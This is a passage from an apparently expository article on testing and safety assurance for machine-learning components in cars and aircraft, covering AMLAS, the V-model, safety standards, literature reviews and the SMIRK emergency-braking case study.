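1. Define what the machine-learning component does in the system, and which safety requirements apply to it.
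2. Translate these into requirements that developers can measure on the component.
3. Derive requirements for the data, then collect data that meet them.
4. Train candidate networks and select one.
5. Verify the selected network on data that its developers have not used.
6. Integrate it into the system and check that it still meets the safety requirements.

Each stage produces documents and part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument breaks a claim into smaller claims until a test result or another document supports each one. An assessor can also trace the argument backward, from a test result to the safety requirement behind it.

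Paterson and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector. When its data contain too few pictures with heavy rain, the developers add synthetic ones. During verification, testers increase artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, which happens at a level of 0.5 in an illustrative graph. The detector passes if fog in normal operation stays below that level. Otherwise, the developers may have to change the robustness requirement and collect more data. This connects the stages, but somebody still has to work out how many metres of visibility a fog level of 0.5 corresponds to.

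AMLAS also calls for verification data in which difficult cases are more common than in everyday use, so a team that has promised a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 needs a representative test set as well.

In the last stage, developers write down their assumptions about the computer, the sensors and the software libraries, and test whether the integrated network still performs as required. The 0.1 seconds per picture in the pedestrian example would be one of these assumptions. AMLAS does not cover testing of the complete system, and Paterson and colleagues refer readers to separate guidance for it. A team that followed only AMLAS would probably discover that the computer was too slow, but not that the brakes were too weak.

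### The evidence for each link

Engineers of safety-critical systems often use the V-model, whose left side goes from requirements down to detailed design and whose right side goes back up through tests of each level. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) keeps the V but changes its steps. Engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, then decide how much training data each scenario needs and how accurate the network must be in it. A separate team writes its own requirements for the test data and collects that data itself. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that suggests the requirements are sound.

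The report also adds an "outer loop" for systems that will meet things nobody planned for. When the system detects something new, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle, engineers collect training and test data for it, retrain the network and adapt the software that plans the car's path.

For most links in the chain, there is a published method and some evidence:

| Link | Published method | Evidence | What is missing |
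|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement to data | Lists of conditions with pairwise coverage (Gladisch and colleagues) | 21 tests covered every pair in a simulated scene | Proof that the list is complete, and a link from coverage to failure rate |
| Data to trained network | A limit for the network from a model of the system (Peleska and colleagues) | A calculation with estimated failure rates and invented test results | A test on real recordings |
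| Trained to converted network | A search for inputs on which the versions disagree (Odena and Goodfellow) | Disagreements near 70% of the starting pictures, for one digit classifier | A limit on disagreement that follows from vehicle safety |
| Network to integrated software | A separate oracle for each module (Wang and colleagues) | 35% of 363 collisions had a single module as their cause | A way to calculate how many network errors the other modules can absorb |
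| Stored pictures to closed-loop simulation | The same scenarios in both (Ul Haq and colleagues) | Offline tests missed 67% of online failures | A reliable rule for when offline results are enough |
| Simulation to road | Matched simulated and real drives (Ul Haq and colleagues) | Average steering errors differed by 0.6° to 2.0° | A comparison of how the cars moved |
| Operation to earlier tests | The outer loop (National Academies) | A recommendation, without an experiment | Evidence that the new tests prevent similar failures |

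The strongest evidence shows where the results of two stages differ. This is a good reason not to skip a stage, but it doesn't give testers a pass mark. Peleska and colleagues come closest to one by setting a limit of 4 per cent missed obstacles for a neural network used on railways. However, that limit assumes independence, which only tests of the integrated system could check.

In the outer loop, testers measure how well a system recognises new things by setting aside some known kinds of object and treating them as new. The National Academies point out that the result is valid only if these objects represent the new things the system will meet later, which nobody can check before deployment.

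### What the reviews found

In 2019, Zhang and Li compared the research with IEC 61508-3, the software part of a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. They sorted their 83 papers by four phases of the standard's life cycle and nine properties that it asks for, such as completeness and repeatability. Not every property applies to every phase, so their table has 19 combinations. Eight of these contain no paper at all:

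| Phase | Combinations | Without any paper |
|---|---|---|
| Software architecture design | 7 | 2 |
| Module testing and integration | 4 | 1 |
| Integration of hardware and software | 4 | 3 |
| Software verification | 4 | 2 |

The papers are also unevenly distributed. Within architecture design, 31 concern how well people can understand a network, while one concerns whether the design correctly follows the safety requirements. The phase with the fewest papers is the integration of hardware and software, where a team would discover if its computer were too slow.

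No paper dealt with a precisely defined test configuration in any of the three phases where the table lists it. For a neural network, a configuration would have to include at least the version of the weights, the preparation of the pictures, the processor and the simulator. Without this record, a team can't tell whether two stages tested the same thing, and may be unable to reproduce a late failure in an earlier stage. But Zhang and Li note that this property was outside the scope of the papers they had selected. The empty cells therefore suggest that researchers rarely write about test configurations, but are only weak evidence that engineers neglect them.

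Zhang and Li give only one of the 83 papers as an example of work that connects different stages of testing, a 2017 proposal by Vishnukumar and colleagues to use machine learning for testing driver assistance both in the laboratory and on the road. They also observed a growing interest in combining several testing and verification techniques over the whole life cycle.

Later reviews have covered more papers but haven't sorted them by project stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises a review by Tambon and colleagues of 217 studies on certifying safety-critical machine learning. The review groups the studies under the research topics of robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification and safe reinforcement learning, so the larger number of papers doesn't show that the gaps between stages have closed. According to Borg and colleagues, most research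 on testing machine learning still used collections of images without a running system around them.

Closed-loop testing has grown a great deal since Zhang and Li's search ended in 2018. All the studies in the previous section that tested networks controlling a simulated car are more recent, so there are now more connections between neighbouring stages. Few of these studies start from a safety requirement.

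### Tests in real projects

Researchers can also look at the tests that developers write. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, examined the test code of 11 open-source projects, including the driving platform Apollo, a speech recogniser and a document archive. All of them had unit tests, tests of the input data and tests of the trained model on its own. Tests that combine components were much rarer:

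| Type of test | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Unit, input data and model tests | 100% |
| Integration tests | 33% |
| Regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything | 33% |
| End-to-end tests | 11% |
| Contract tests, which check that two components agree on the data they exchange | 0% |

The percentages fit a total of nine projects better than 11, since three projects with regression tests are reported as 33 per cent. This doesn't affect the general pattern. Two bigger limitations are that most of these projects are not safety-critical and that companies may keep their simulations and road tests out of the public code.

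One of the regression tests is a good model for others. After every change to NuPIC, a platform for applications such as anomaly detection, a set of standard experiments runs automatically and fails if accuracy falls below fixed thresholds. This connects each new version with the previous ones, and anyone can read the thresholds. However, in the three projects that had regression tests, they made up an average of only 1.43 per cent of the test cases.

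Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at a large car manufacturer what they needed from research. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five rated their importance from 1 to 5. Two questions shared the highest average, 4.4. One was how the architecture of a driving system affects its testing. The other was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, in which learned components turn sensor data into driving decisions without the usual separate modules. Three other questions concern links between stages:

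- How can testers show that a simulation is credible enough? (4.2)
- How can evidence for safety remain usable when the network changes often? (3.8)
- How can testers check the quality of data when the data act as the requirement? (3.6)

For the two top questions, Song and colleagues searched 1,389 papers and found 17 relevant ones. Sixteen are about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one is about completeness. This was a quick review for one company, and it covered only end-to-end systems, so it probably left out useful work on modular ones. Even so, researchers have published far more on finding failures than on deciding when to stop looking for them.

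The reactions of the 21 practitioners who discussed the papers explain why some connections are hard to make. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings, which engineers can't freely search or change. If a car brakes late for a pedestrian, they can replay the recording, but they may not be able to move the pedestrian half a metre or make the road wet. The practitioners also doubted whether some generated scenarios were realistic, and several methods needed too many separate tools to fit into existing work.

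They were more positive about a method called CCTest, which uses braking distances and other limits of the vehicle to calculate the hardest situations that a car should still be able to handle. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian would appear at the shortest distance from which the car can still stop. A test like this has a clear pass mark because the car's physical limits determine whether it could have stopped in time.

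### Stages with and without a pass mark

A standard can name a stage, such as "test the integrated network", without specifying when a system has passed it. An example of a pass mark is "confirm pedestrians by the ninth picture in all but 1 in 1,000 approaches on wet roads, with 95 per cent confidence", which gives a quantity, a limit, the conditions and the required confidence. For conventional flight software, DO-178B's requirement of full MC/DC is just as easy to check, although it measures how thoroughly the software was tested, not how often it fails.

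The documents on testing AI are better at naming stages. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) covers the testing of single components, integration, the whole system, acceptance by the customer and maintenance. It also lists measures of structural coverage, including neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage. As a technical report, it informs testers but doesn't impose requirements. It usefully describes how difficult it is to specify acceptance criteria for AI, but leaves testers to solve that problem.

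TS 42119-2, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in November, has more authority because a technical specification can contain requirements. It applies ISO's general software testing standards, including those for test processes and documentation, to AI systems. Consistent documentation makes tests easier to trace, even if it doesn't make them stricter. Under the specification's risk-based approach, testers identify a system's risks and choose suitable tests. Two manufacturers who judge the same risk differently could therefore use different tests and pass marks.

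Three documents matter most for road vehicles:

- **ISO 26262**, whose second edition appeared in 2018, deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. It requires a safety case.
- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, for example because a detector can't see well enough in fog. It first appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022.
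- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components and their data. It is a publicly available specification, which is a less settled form than a full standard.

ISO 21448 explicitly connects late and early tests. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, engineers first verify that the system handles the dangerous scenarios they know about. They then look for unknown ones and add any they find to the known scenarios. The process ends when the remaining risk is "sufficiently small". A developer has to decide what this means for a particular system and how to collect enough evidence for it.

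Aviation has a stronger tradition of measurable criteria, but its guidance on machine learning is still new. In 2024, the European regulator EASA issued the second version of a concept paper on machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper describes what EASA is likely to expect from applicants, but it is not a regulation. The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint project to develop a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

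The lack of universal pass marks is partly justified. As the example shows, the right limit for a pedestrian detector depends on the car's brakes, speed and other sensors, so no standard could set one number for all cars. The National Academies describe the accuracy target as a compromise between the cost of data, the network's errors and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere. A standard could still require developers to state a limit, show how they derived it from a system requirement, and recalculate it when a later stage changes an assumption.

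### A complete case in a simulator

Borg and colleagues describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a commercial-grade simulator. It detects pedestrians with YOLO, a widely used network that finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the image. A second check looks for inputs that differ too much from the training data. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS and ISO 21448, and they document the system's requirements, architecture, data, network, test design and test results. They also went beyond AMLAS by testing the complete system as it brakes in the simulator.

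The safety case became large even though the researchers deliberately kept the operating conditions very limited. AMLAS alone requires 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. A car driving in ordinary traffic would need far more, and every update could make some of them outdated.

Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not developed it. Their work is good evidence that other teams can follow the process, but it doesn't show that the process makes systems safer, because nobody built a comparable system without it. The software and complete safety case are public, so other researchers can rerun the tests. This partly provides the precisely defined configurations that Zhang and Li were looking for.

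The project drew three main lessons, and each affects what a test result means at the next stage.

Simulated pictures were least convincing when they showed no pedestrian, because a simulator contains only objects someone has modelled. If none of them resembles a person, the detector will produce few false alarms, and the team will learn little about how often the car would brake for a statue or a poster.

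How to measure an object detector's accuracy was also less obvious than expected, and the team needed training in it. One common difficulty is deciding how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as a detection. If a network misses 8 per cent of pedestrians when the required overlap is 50 per cent, the same network might miss 12 per cent when testers at the next stage require 60 per cent.

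Finally, the weights in the formula for choosing among trained networks set how many false alarms count as much as one missed pedestrian. This is a safety decision, because a network that misses fewer pedestrians may brake more often for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. Borg and colleagues conclude that the whole team has to agree on this trade-off, not just the person who trains the networks.

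SMIRK's testing ends in the simulator. Without a real car, the project could not test how the brakes perform on a wet road or whether a simulated pedestrian looks enough like a real one. SMIRK is the most complete case here, but it leaves out testing on the car's own computer and on the test track, the two stages that changed the pass mark in the pedestrian example.

### Partial cases from aviation

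Published work on aircraft covers other stages of testing. Julian and colleagues (2016) trained a network to replace the large tables of decisions in a collision-avoidance system, because a network takes up much less memory. Of the 83 papers Zhang and Li reviewed, they count this as the only one that addresses the correctness of the software architecture, and they report that the network preserved the required safety performance. The original tables contain an answer for each situation they list, so testers can use them as the oracle, which a pedestrian detector doesn't allow. They can also test the table and network versions in the same simulated encounters.

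This makes the network easier to trace to a requirement, but any mistake in the table passes into the network, and comparing the two will not reveal it. The simulated encounters can reveal it if the simulation accurately models how aircraft and pilots behave.

For the operation stage, Paterson and colleagues cite work by Denney and Pai on uncrewed aircraft that taxi with the help of convolutional networks. Denney and Pai derive measurements to monitor while the aircraft is moving, and ways to recover if those measurements leave the safe range. Engineers can also use such monitoring to check the assumptions behind earlier tests. For example, if the network's position error on wet tarmac is twice the value assumed in simulation, they know which simulated runs to repeat.
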